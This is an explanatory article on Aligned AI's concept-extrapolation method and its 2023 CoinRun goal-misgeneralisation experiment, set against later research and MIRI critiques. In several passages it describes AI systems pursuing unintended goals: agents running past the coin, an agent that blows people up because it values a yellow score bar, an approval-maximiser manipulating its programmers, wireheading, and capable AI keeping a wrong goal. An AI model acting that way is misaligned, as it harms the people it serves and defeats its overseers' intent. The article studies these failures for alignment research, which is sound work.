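When Armstrong announced the CoinRun result in 2023, he wrote that the company had methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback, and that he would describe them another day. The accompanying paper more cautiously stated in a footnote that the agent would ultimately be able to make the selection itself, in "subsequent papers". No description of such a method seems to have appeared.

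The 2025 paper on ACE does not give a method for choosing the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues address an easier problem than concept extrapolation. They call it diverse generalisation and describe it as an intermediate goal. The task is to produce a set of classifiers from which someone can pick the right one using a few labels from the new setting. They allow for an "extrapolation" function that would turn the set into the desired concept, but do not specify one. Their "model selection" uses no labels, but it chooses training settings rather than the intended concept.

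The measurement-tampering test comes closest to an automatic choice, since the researchers could identify the outcome head without labelling a disputed case. But this still depended on human judgement, because it worked only if they already knew from the task which way the heads would disagree. The same approach would not work in CoinRun, where an agent can get the coin without reaching the end, or the reverse.

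The labels and unlabelled examples do not show which candidate people wanted, so choosing one requires outside knowledge. An automatic method therefore needs a reason to prefer one kind of goal. A preference for simplicity would favour running to the right, which is the original mistake. Always picking the less simple candidate would lead the agent to the coin, but it would fail a customer who wanted HappyFaces pictures sorted by their text.

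Armstrong has suggested better reasons for choosing between candidates. He told the AXRP podcast that he hoped to find a formula for identifying wireheading without referring to human values. It would be based on how much of the world is involved, since an AI can take control of how its reward is measured by changing a small part of the world, whereas the real goal concerns a much larger part. An AI could then discard any candidate that counts as wireheading. He gave this a 40% chance of working. It would help with the happy videos, but probably not with CoinRun, since running to the right doesn't tamper with how reward is measured.

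His essay on reward splintering describes another route, in which an AI finds a broader concept that reconciles its candidates. In his example, an AI works as both a police officer and a social worker, and is rewarded for enforcing the law and for making people happy. The two goals never conflicted in training. If the AI later notices that its programmers approve of both, it could infer that approval was the underlying goal and use that to settle conflicts. This seems sensible for a police officer who understands what the approval is for, but an AI that only maximised approval might learn to manipulate its programmers.

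### When people have no settled answer

All these methods work best if there is an intended concept to find. For cases like the teddy bears, where people have not made up their minds, Armstrong accepts in his essay that several extrapolations may be equally legitimate. The AI should then use a conservative mixture of them and stop expecting to learn more.

For the teddies, that probably means not making them, since few people would object to a company that stuck to ordinary products. Other cases have no such safe default. Armstrong has also imagined imperfect computer copies of human brains, which could end death but might destroy something people value by subtly changing their personalities or erasing some of their memories. If the AI refused to make the copies, everyone would go on dying. A cautious AI still has to decide how bad each outcome is, and people have not settled that question.

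## What was done in the CoinRun experiment, and what were the results?

In 2023 Aligned AI tried two of these methods, asking a person and averaging the candidates, on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. In new levels with the coin in a random place, a standard agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. An agent that pursued the average got it 65.42% of the time, and one that had a person's answer got it 71.70%.

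### The game

OpenAI originally built CoinRun to test game-playing agents on levels they had never seen. Researchers had often trained and tested agents on the same levels, so a high score might only mean that an agent had memorised them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, which generates a practically endless supply of new levels.

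The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed obstacles and moving monsters lie between them, and touching either kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An ideal player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

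The obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that scored well on new levels had therefore carried its skills over, but it could have been pursuing either the coin or the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

The test that Aligned AI used first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. The team later revised the paper and retitled it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then put it in new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level. It sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but otherwise went past it.

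The team also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. They counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal failures, in which it misses the coin and reaches the end. Goal failures became rarer as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose. A commenter on the team's post about the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), noted that 2% was enough to cut them to about a third.

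The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common. Perhaps a few random coins teach an agent that running right is not enough, but don't give it enough practice at the harder task of finding the coin. This was only a guess, but a single success rate can be hard to interpret because an agent may acquire a better goal and worse skills at the same time.

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, all with rewards. Aligned AI's challenge was to correct the goal using far fewer levels and no rewards.

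### What the standard agent learned

A standard agent gets many of the randomly placed coins, so it might have some weak interest in them. The DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* tested this by making the coin invisible. Its agent, which was trained with a different algorithm, earned almost the same reward as before, so it evidently collected only the coins that happened to be in its way.

Koch and colleagues examined what had replaced the coin as the goal. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The team then changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood just in front of the wall,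 but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so "get to the end of the level" only approximately describes the agent's goal.

It is less clear whether the agent's network detects the coin at all. An earlier article, *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a CoinRun network on ordinary levels and identified an internal feature that seemed to detect coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins, no single feature did so reliably. Several features responded to coins, but some of them also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. A commenter also pointed out that their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.

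Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found stronger evidence that the coin is missing. They let a standard agent hand over to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain which move to make. This raised the score, but the agent rarely asked for help when it encountered the coin. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than asking based on the agent's uncertainty.

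To find out what information was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first controller received the game image. It called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the standard agent's internal features, and called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not capture the coin, because the agent did not need to track it separately during training.

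If they are right, a method that works only from a trained agent's own features has little chance of discovering that the coin might be the goal. ACE avoided this problem in CoinRun by working from images of the game.

### How Aligned AI trained its agent

Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent as the 2021 team had, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The ACE agent also began with ordinary levels, which supplied examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example combined the two most recent images, because a single image does not show which way the character is moving. A bar across the top showed the agent's action as a shade of grey.

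The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly to the right, received no rewards, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. That is at most 2,500 time steps, compared with the original 200 million. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many levels, and that the company wanted an AI to work out the right goal the first time it met something unfamiliar.

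An ideal player needs at least fifty steps to finish a level, so most of these recordings probably stopped well before the right-hand end. They would have included some coins far from the end wall, but few end walls without a coin. ACE therefore probably had to separate the two goals mostly using examples of coins far from the end wall.

ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced the two candidate reward functions, $R_0$ for reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ for getting the coin. The researchers used these to make two agents. The prudent agent pursued the average of the two reward functions. For the other agent, a person chose between two pictures, one for each candidate. The paper says the agent "could" do this with a human overseer, and does not identify who made the choice. It was presumably one of the researchers, who already knew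 the answer.

After $R_1$ was chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with random coins. It still received no reward from the game and scored its behaviour with its own estimate of $R_1$, so any mistakes in that estimate affected what it learned. The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the original training, which suggests that the agent mostly redirected its existing skills. The standard agent had no extra training in the new levels, and the paper does not specify how much the prudent agent had.

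### The scores

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. As a baseline, they used a policy that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. It got the coin in more than half the levels, because a character that keeps moving right often runs into the coin by accident. The researchers judged the other agents by how far they exceeded this baseline.

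| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's small lead over the baseline comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends rather than from seeking the coin. This explanation fits the earlier result with invisible coins.

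They describe the ACE agent's result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, based on the last column, where 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. The ACE agent got about 21% more coins, not four times as many, though that is still a large difference over 50,000 levels. It missed the coin in 28.30% of them, or about 14,000 levels.

The prudent agent's result is more impressive than its position in the table suggests. It scored 6.29 points higher than the standard agent, about half of the ACE agent's 12.57-point gain, without anyone choosing the goal.

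The random choice of levels would change each score by less than half a point. Differences between training runs could matter more, since two agents trained the same way can perform differently. The paper reports one score for each agent and doesn't estimate this variation.

### Two levels on film

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the standard agent and the ACE agent on individual levels, and published videos of two of them.

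In the first video, which shows a short level, both agents jump over the coin and land to the right of it. The ACE agent then turns back and gets the coin. The standard agent carries on to the right-hand wall and jumps up and down against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. Reaching the wall does not end a level, so the agent can keep jumping until time runs out. A policy that had only become better at moving right would not turn back, so this video is clearer evidence of a changed goal than a higher score would be.

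In the second level, the coin is close to some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left and never approaches the coin. The ACE agent jumps straight to it, which ends the level before the monsters can reach the agent. According to the researchers, the agents behave differently because one heading for the right-hand end would have to get past the monsters, while one that only needs the coin can ignore what would happen afterwards.

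### Why the two papers' scores differ

A footnote in the 2023 paper notes that the standard agent's 59.13% is quite different from the 2021 team's published result for a similar agent. It adds that one of the earlier paper's authors considered the new scoring method reasonable and confirmed that the two papers used different baselines.

The footnote does not explain the earlier baseline, but the two teams counted different things. Armstrong and colleagues counted every level in which the agent got the coin. Koch and colleagues counted the levels in which it reached the end without getting the coin, and put levels where it died or got stuck in a separate category.

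Suppose an agent plays 100 levels. It gets the coin in 59, runs past it to the end in 25, and dies or gets stuck in 16. The first method gives a success rate of 59%, and the second gives a goal-failure rate of 25%. Both are correct, but calculating one from the other requires knowing how often the agent died or got stuck.

The choice of method also affects how a failure is interpreted. In the video with the monsters, the standard agent stays on the left side. The 2021 team would have counted this as a failure of capability, since the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. The 2023 paper presents it as a consequence of having the wrong goal.

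### Versions of the paper and public accounts

Armstrong and colleagues posted three versions of the paper between 28 September and 1 November 2023. The second and third differ only in how they list the researchers' affiliations. The main results seem to have stayed the same since the first version, because Kahn, writing the day it appeared, gave 59% for the standard agent, 72% for ACE and 50 levels of exploration.

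The public descriptions of the experiment differ from the paper much more than the paper's versions differ from one another. Aligned AI announced in its press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, that ACE "figures out to go for the coin, even without new reward information". ACE's 72% score depended on a person choosing between two pictures, but neither the release nor Kahn's article mentions that person. Without that choice, ACE scored 65%.

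Kahn's article also describes the comparison differently from the paper. It describes the baseline as an agent "performing random actions", but all three of its possible moves went right, which is why it found so many coins. The article attributes the 59% to the best previous AI software, but the figure came from a standard agent that Aligned AI had trained.

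## Did the CoinRun result solve goal misgeneralisation?

The CoinRun result did not solve goal misgeneralisation in general. In one game, ACE helped an agent get clearly more coins once a person had chosen the goal, and nobody outside Aligned AI seems to have repeated the experiment. The company claimed more than this, and it made stronger claims to larger audiences.

Armstrong announced only "progress on goal generalisation" to other alignment researchers. The paper's title ends with "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", but in the abstract Armstrong and colleagues claimed to solve only "one of the key standard challenges" in the field, without new reward information in the new environment. They hoped the method "could scale to a full solution".

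The strongest claims were in the press release, where Aligned AI called itself the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark and Gorman described the result as "a seismic shift for countless industries". Her examples included cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never encountered. Kahn wrote more cautiously that the method could make self-driving cars and robots far more reliable if it held up in real-world testing.

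"Surpass" is an odd word for this test, because Langosco and colleagues designed it to demonstrate a failure and set no passing score. Their standard agents also never saw the changed levels before the test, whereas ACE had explored 50 of them.

### How large was the improvement?

The "more than fourfold" improvement compares two margins over the random rightward policy, 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent. Because the second margin is small, the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If the random policy had scored 50% instead of 55.5% and the agents' scores had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 2.4. At 58%, it would have been 12.

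Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. This is arguably fairer, because such an agent ignores the coin but can still dodge monsters, which a random policy can't. Hiding the coin hardly changed the standard agent's reward in the DeepMind paper, so this baseline would probably be close to 59% in Aligned AI's levels. The standard agent's margin would then almost vanish, making the ratio meaningless. The ACE agent would still be about 12.57 points ahead, so that lead is more informative than the ratio.

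It amounts to about 31% of the coins that the standard agent missed. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of those coins any agent could get, since some may lie where even a skilled player usually dies. The natural comparison is an agent trained with the true reward on levels with randomly placed coins. The paper gives no score for such an agent, so the best achievable score is unknown. The table shows how much the interpretation of the result depends on that score.

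| Best achievable score (assumed) | Share of the possible gain made by the ACE agent | Share made by the prudent agent |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 40% |
| 85% | 49% | 24% |
| 95% | 35% | 18% |
| 100% | 31% | 15% |

ACE came close to solving this version of CoinRun if the best achievable score is 75%, but left most of the problem unsolved if it is 95%.

Trinh and colleagues trained such an agent as the expert that their standard agent could call on. They also trained two controllers to switch between the standard agent and the expert, and both did much better than the expert playing alone.

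### Would another training run give the same score?

Sampling error is far too small to explain a lead of 12.57 points, but luck in training could have affected the scores.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much that kind of luck can matter. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. In each experiment they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, although nearly all could navigate equally well.

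The explanation seems to be that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either, and the seed influences which. In a further batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

Seeds matter less for the standard agent in CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues found the same failure across several seeds. But Aligned AI's procedure added more sources of randomness, including the 50 levels the agent explored, the training of the candidate reward functions and the retraining of the agent. When Daniels and colleagues later tested ACE on pictures of birds, one version's accuracy on its hardest group varied by 12.8 points either way between runs. The task was different, and the version of the algorithm may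 have been too, but that variation is a good reason to want more than one run of Aligned AI's procedure.

### What did the extra training do?

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had 100,000 time steps of practice in levels with randomly placed coins. Nobody ran a simple control for this difference, which would have been a third agent with the same practice, rewarded for reaching the right-hand end. Any improvement in its score would have come from practice alone. The improvement would probably have been small, because the practice was so short and because practice at running right would not teach an agent to turn back for a coin, as the ACE agent does in one of the videos.

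The short retraining may also have left some of the old goal in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to find one coloured shape and then, in most cases, a second one. They tested 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, many of which the agents had never seen. After the second stage of training, the agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first goal, even when those features had nothing to do with the second.

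In those mazes the two stages were equally long. In CoinRun the second stage was tiny compared with the first, so the ACE agent could easily have kept some tendency to go right. This might explain some of the 28.3% of coins it missed. Aligned AI could have checked by counting how often the agent died and how often it ran past the coin to the end, as the 2021 team did. Deaths would suggest that the agent lacked skill, while running past the coin would suggest that its goal had only partly changed.

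### Did ACE use new reward information?

In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues say that the method used no new information about the reward. This is true of the step that produced the two candidate reward functions, and of the prudent agent, which pursued their average. It is not true of the agent that scored 71.70%, because a person told that agent which of two situations deserved a high reward. This was only a little information, but it was exactly what the training data lacked.

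Armstrong's announcement acknowledged this, saying ACE needed no human input "apart from the one bit of feedback". That is very little input, but it was enough only because ACE had already narrowed the possible goals to two. This narrowing is the most impressive part of the result.

ACE's prudent agent, which received no answer, recovered about 15% of the coins that the standard agent missed. Armstrong wrote that it doubled the standard agent's margin over the baseline, but its margin was 2.7 times as large (9.92 against 3.63). However, the prudent agent valued the coin and the right-hand end equally, so it had not identified the coin as the goal.

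So none of the agents found the goal "just as a human would", the phrase in Aligned AI's press release. A person had given the answer to the agent that settled on the coin, and the agent that got no answer did not settle on a goal. A human player would probably go for the coin because coins are prizes in many other games. In the experiment, the person who chose between the pictures supplied that knowledge.

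Kahn reported that ACE determined on its own which of its two hypotheses was right, by testing them on the new levels. But the agent received no rewards in those levels, so the tests could not have shown which was right. An image of a coin in the middle of a level is equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

The difference matters for the company's intended uses. Kahn compared the CoinRun failure to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road. In his account, the car's training data showed pedestrians only at crosswalks, so its software had learned to detect crosswalks instead of people. ACE, as tested, would first have needed recordings of people crossing elsewhere, and then someone to say which concept was right. Kahn noted that preventing the crash would have required the software to be right the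 first time it encountered an unfamiliar situation.

If the car had already had the concepts of a pedestrian and a crosswalk, it could easily have been cautious by braking for either. The hard part would have been forming the concept of a pedestrian before encountering one outside a crosswalk.

### One game out of several

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in four games, and Aligned AI reported results for one of them, CoinRun. CoinRun suits ACE well because the agent gets its reward when both possible goals, the coin and the end wall, are on the screen, and a person can easily tell them apart.

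In another of the four games, Keys and Chests, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting a key. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrates on finding keys does well. In the test mazes, which have twice as many keys as chests, the agent goes out of its way to collect every key before it opens the last chest, although half the keys are useless. Occasionally it spends the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

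The rewards in this game are not ambiguous in the way CoinRun's are. Picking up a key never earned a reward, so the training record shows that the reward was for chests. The agent went wrong because valuing keys had been a useful habit during training. ACE looks for different meanings that fit the rewards equally well, and here it might find no second meaning to ask about. Relearning the reward from the record and retraining the agent might help, but that would be a different remedy. So even a perfect method for ambiguous rewards might leave some goal misgeneralisation unsolved.

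### Comments on the announcement

The announcement drew few comments. One reader reasonably asked what ACE was, since the company had not published the algorithm. Armstrong had written that the algorithm and some demonstrations would be available for testing soon, but the version published two years later did not include the CoinRun agent.

In the labelled pictures of the announcement's second example, smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one. Armstrong reported that ACE had separated expression from colour, although colour is much easier for a network to learn, but he gave no scores. Another reader asked how this could work without a lot of earlier training or specialised knowledge, and how anyone could know that the two classifiers really used expression and colour. Accuracy on pictures where expression and colour conflict would have done much to answer the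 second question.

This reader also thought ACE resembled cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI treats a person's behaviour as evidence about the reward it should pursue, and asked how ACE avoided that approach's problems.

Roger Dearnaley, who has written about how AIs might learn human values, questioned whether dangerous AIs would need such a method. In his view, AI becomes extremely dangerous roughly when it can reliably do science, because it can then improve itself. But doing science requires noticing when old concepts stop working and designing experiments to choose between hypotheses. Seeing a coin in the middle of a level, such an AI would realise that its experience fitted two goals. It would give them roughly equal probability, then try each one or ask a person, and update until it was reasonably sure. He thought an AI that couldn't do this would be much less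 dangerous, unless it had superhuman powers of persuasion or someone gave it control of weapons.

Part of this argument is persuasive. An AI that can do science should be able to generate the second hypothesis without a special algorithm, and might do so in settings far beyond CoinRun. But one of his two experiments, trying each goal, would teach the agent nothing here because it gets no reward in the new levels. It would have to ask.

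Dearnaley also assumes that the AI treats its goal as a hypothesis about what people want. An agent that already values reaching the right-hand end might understand that its designers meant the coin and still keep running right. His argument works for an AI that is trying to learn its designers' intentions, and building such an AI is a large part of the alignment problem.

### Replications and later methods

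No one seems to have independently replicated the ACE result. The DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* reproduced the original failure in CoinRun, but it appeared a year before ACE. Other researchers could not have repeated Aligned AI's experiment in 2023 without the algorithm.

Later research on the same failure has mostly ignored the result. Trinh and colleagues, whose agent asked an expert for help in CoinRun, wrote in 2024 that to their knowledge they were the first to study asking for help with goal misgeneralisation. Aligned AI had used ACE to ask a person a question in the same game a year earlier, but Trinh and colleagues do not cite ACE.

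ACE makes one query, about the goal, whereas the agent in the 2024 experiment requested the next move, possibly many times in a level, and learned nothing lasting from the replies. The agent's score improved whichever rule determined when it made a request. One rule used an anomaly detector, a program that measures how unusual an image is compared with those from training. When the detector worked from raw images, it helped barely more than a rule based on the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Members of the same group later built a set of tests for the general problem of when an agent should hand over control, described in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

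A language model can also take the person's place. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese lay in or near the top right corner. They described the set-up to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how training might go wrong. In 80% of attempts, its answer included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward function on its preferences.

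The mouse generalised better for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It did not improve when the region was a single square, so that the cheese was always in the corner. ACE made progress under the equivalent condition in CoinRun, although the games differ too much for a direct comparison.

Armstrong later tried to remove the need for outside advice, using a small game of his own in which the player rescues people by drilling through obstacles. An agent learned its reward from recordings in which a yellow score bar grew with each rescue. It came to value yellow in that part of the screen. Every explosion brought up a large yellow frowning face, so the agent blew people up. It then detected that its high-scoring images looked nothing like those in the recordings. It relearned the reward using the high-scoring images as examples of low reward, and went back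 to rescuing people.

A reader who reran the code found that the relearned reward still responded to the score bar growing by itself, scoring 0.60 on that test compared with 0.58 before the correction. It hardly responded to a rescue during which the bar stayed still. The agent had given up the explosions without learning that the goal was to make rescues.

The best-developed alternative changes which levels an agent trains on. Suppose that 1% of CoinRun training levels have the coin in a random place. An agent that always runs to the end can still earn about 99% of the possible reward, so ordinary training has little reason to correct it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, focus instead on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent can expect there:

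$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected reward in that level. An agent that ignores the coin has almost no regret in ordinary levels and a lot in the rare ones. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent then trains on them. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any mixture of levels. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that only comes close to the best average reward in training.

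The researchers tested the idea in three grid mazes, not in CoinRun. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while every version of the new method worked with 1%. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal (such as reaching the cheese) from the unintended one (such as reaching the corner). Without those scores, the adversary had to estimate them from experience, and in a version of Keys and Chests its estimates were so poor that the method did worse than ordinary training.

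This is stronger evidence than Aligned AI offered, with a proof, several environments and repeated training runs, but it concerns an easier version of the problem. The method needs a reliable reward in the levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, which ACE did not have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation a "critical, open problem" and suggest that future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in those rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty. They do not cite the CoinRun paper, but this is very close to the problem Aligned AI set out to solve.

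## How did outside researchers judge the programme?

Most outside researchers who examined the programme thought Aligned AI had chosen a real problem but doubted that its method would help with the most dangerous AI systems. The detailed criticisms date from 2022, the year before the CoinRun paper, so they concern Armstrong's theory, the company's plans and its work on images.

The sharpest critics were Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, then colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that was very pessimistic about advanced AI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares explained why he thought most of about a dozen research plans avoided the central problem. He wrote nearly all of it as imaginary conversations with the researchers, but for concept extrapolation he printed real messages, because he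 could not work out Armstrong's views from the published writing, and Armstrong and Gorman preferred to be quoted rather than paraphrased.

### Does work on small systems carry over?

Bensinger's part of the exchange began in 2022 with a Twitter reply to Armstrong's post about why he was founding the company. He took the plan to be an industry standard under which AI systems would become cautious and ask for guidance in ambiguous situations, and which would rise as researchers learned more about alignment. He accepted that once AGI exists, people will need an aligned version very quickly. But he expected little overlap between making an image classifier cautious and making an AGI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He argued that most of the difficulty with AGI comes from new kinds of risk, so work on classifiers would draw effort away from the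 problem that mattered.

Gorman conceded part of this by email, agreeing that aligning AGI is more than a larger version of making narrow AI reliable. But she argued that because nobody knows when or where superintelligence will appear, developers need to build the foundations of alignment into every AI they make now, which requires a version of the problem small enough to study today. She thought some methods for giving an AI a strong understanding of human values might carry over to more capable systems, and called this "a hopeful statement". Her argument explains why researchers might have to start with a smaller problem, but it doesn't explain why that problem would include the hard part of aligning AGI.

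Armstrong wrote that, after many years of work, he and his colleagues had concluded that philosophy, mathematics and modelling were no longer yielding insight, perhaps temporarily, into extending reward functions. They now needed practical experiments, which had already improved his understanding of model splintering. On AXRP in September 2022, he said he had started with a theory meant for advanced AI and looked for the simplest non-trivial problem it applied to, and was not trying to build up from image classifiers to superintelligence. He learned, among other things, that gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, was enough to produce several candidates, which had not been clear beforehand. He added that toy examples have a good record in physics, where thought experiments about falling objects helped lead to relativity.

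The comparison with physics depends on classifiers and AGI being alike in the ways that matter, which is what Bensinger disputed. We can learn about planets from a falling cannonball because the same laws apply to both.

Commenters on Soares's post had a similar argument. One noted that scientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time on animal brains. Another replied with a guess at Soares's view: a complete understanding of how a system such as GPT-3 reasons would certainly be useful, but current research was nowhere near providing one, and once something comparable to a human brain existed, researchers would have little time to study it before someone caused a disaster. A third, who had worked on another of the plans Soares criticised, suspected that nobody yet understood the central problem well enough to attack it directly, and saw value in making progress where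 it was possible, a defence Armstrong could also have made.

On AXRP, Filan asked whether work on happy faces would reveal much about how to extend the concept of legal equality. Armstrong thought it might, but his own account of legal equality suggests that the two problems differ. People have strong, conflicting feelings about fairness that depend heavily on how someone tells the story. Legal equality is a fairly simple rule that societies distilled from those feelings, and Armstrong thought that people who started again from the same feelings might end up with something quite different. The rule was a new construction, whereas both HappyFaces concepts are already present in the pictures. The algorithm only has to separate them, so it could become very good at the task without ever constructing a concept.

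Bensinger also objected to calling this kind of work alignment. He argued that researchers used the word for the AGI problem, and that if they kept hearing that image classifiers and Go programs were "aligned", they might believe they were making progress on it when they weren't. Neither founder answered this in the exchange that Soares published. In a 2023 press release, the company later presented a result in one video game as a turning point for industry in general, which gave Bensinger's objection some support.

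His remaining objection was about priorities. He accepted that someone would have to solve value extrapolation eventually, but thought a lack of interpretability (the ability to understand what happens inside a trained network) was holding the field back more. Gorman answered that Aligned AI was working towards the aims of interpretability, and doing it better than existing approaches. Armstrong said, as an example, that when the algorithm asks a person to label a smiling face marked "SAD", the picture directly shows the person the reward functions the algorithm is comparing.

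This provides real but limited insight. As Armstrong acknowledged, people still don't know which features the algorithm is using. The picture shows only that two candidates disagree about one case. Bensinger wanted tools for understanding a far more capable system, including how it would behave in cases nobody had thought to check.

### The sharp left turn

Soares's own objection rests on a forecast he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the settings it trained in, and that it will quickly become very capable in many fields. He does not expect its alignment to carry over. He argues that almost anything an AI encounters can help it reason better, because bad predictions fail whatever the AI's goal is, but very little will correct a wrong goal in an AI that reasons well.

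Soares draws the idea from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human desires served that end well enough. Then people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of their ability had accumulated in culture and textbooks instead of genes, too fast for natural selection to adjust their desires. Soares expects many of an AI's gains in ability to come from outside its training too. If so, training could not correct its goals at the same pace.

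The forecast can be disputed, and Soares himself gave one argument against it. Nobody was steering evolution, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals and train against them, and a little cleverness might be enough. He thought this argument amounted to hoping for the best.

If he is right, concept extrapolation should be relevant, since it aims to keep an AI's goals sound while its model of the world changes. Soares recognized this and wrote that work on model splintering sounded potentially promising. He said he might count it among the few approaches that could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations, which was high praise by his standards. But he had often found Armstrong's ideas less promising once he looked into the details, so he asked for an example of research on image classifiers that would help with the left turn.

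Armstrong replied that an AI in a simple environment learns a simple proxy for what people want. When its model of the world later becomes more complicated, because the AI has become smarter or the world has changed, pursuing that proxy can do harm. Aligned AI wanted the reward function to update whenever the world model does. He wrote that capability increases "should lead immediately to alignment increases", or at least to changes in alignment. He offered HappyFaces as a much simplified example.

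| Armstrong's general account | The equivalent in HappyFaces |
|---|---|
| A typical environment | Labelled pictures in which face and word always match |
| A simple proxy for the goal | The labels on those pictures |
| A more complicated world model | Unlabelled pictures in which face and word can conflict |
| The first step of an increase in alignment | The algorithm produces several candidates for its reward function |

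The HappyFaces benchmark doesn't test the part of the problem that worried Soares. Researchers supply the new pictures and run the algorithm that updates the classifiers. During a sharp left turn, the AI would gain abilities by itself, perhaps quickly and outside any training run. It would then have to make the update itself, and keep doing so, even though it might have no motive to replace a proxy it already cared about.

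Soares used diamonds to isolate this difficulty. He wrote that it would be an enormous advance to know how to build an AGI that predictably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, although nobody should want such a machine. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, so the concept leaves little room for rival interpretations. Developers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to start doing something else after the turn. His example removes most of the ambiguity that Aligned AI works on but leaves the problem he considers hard, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue any chosen concept at all.

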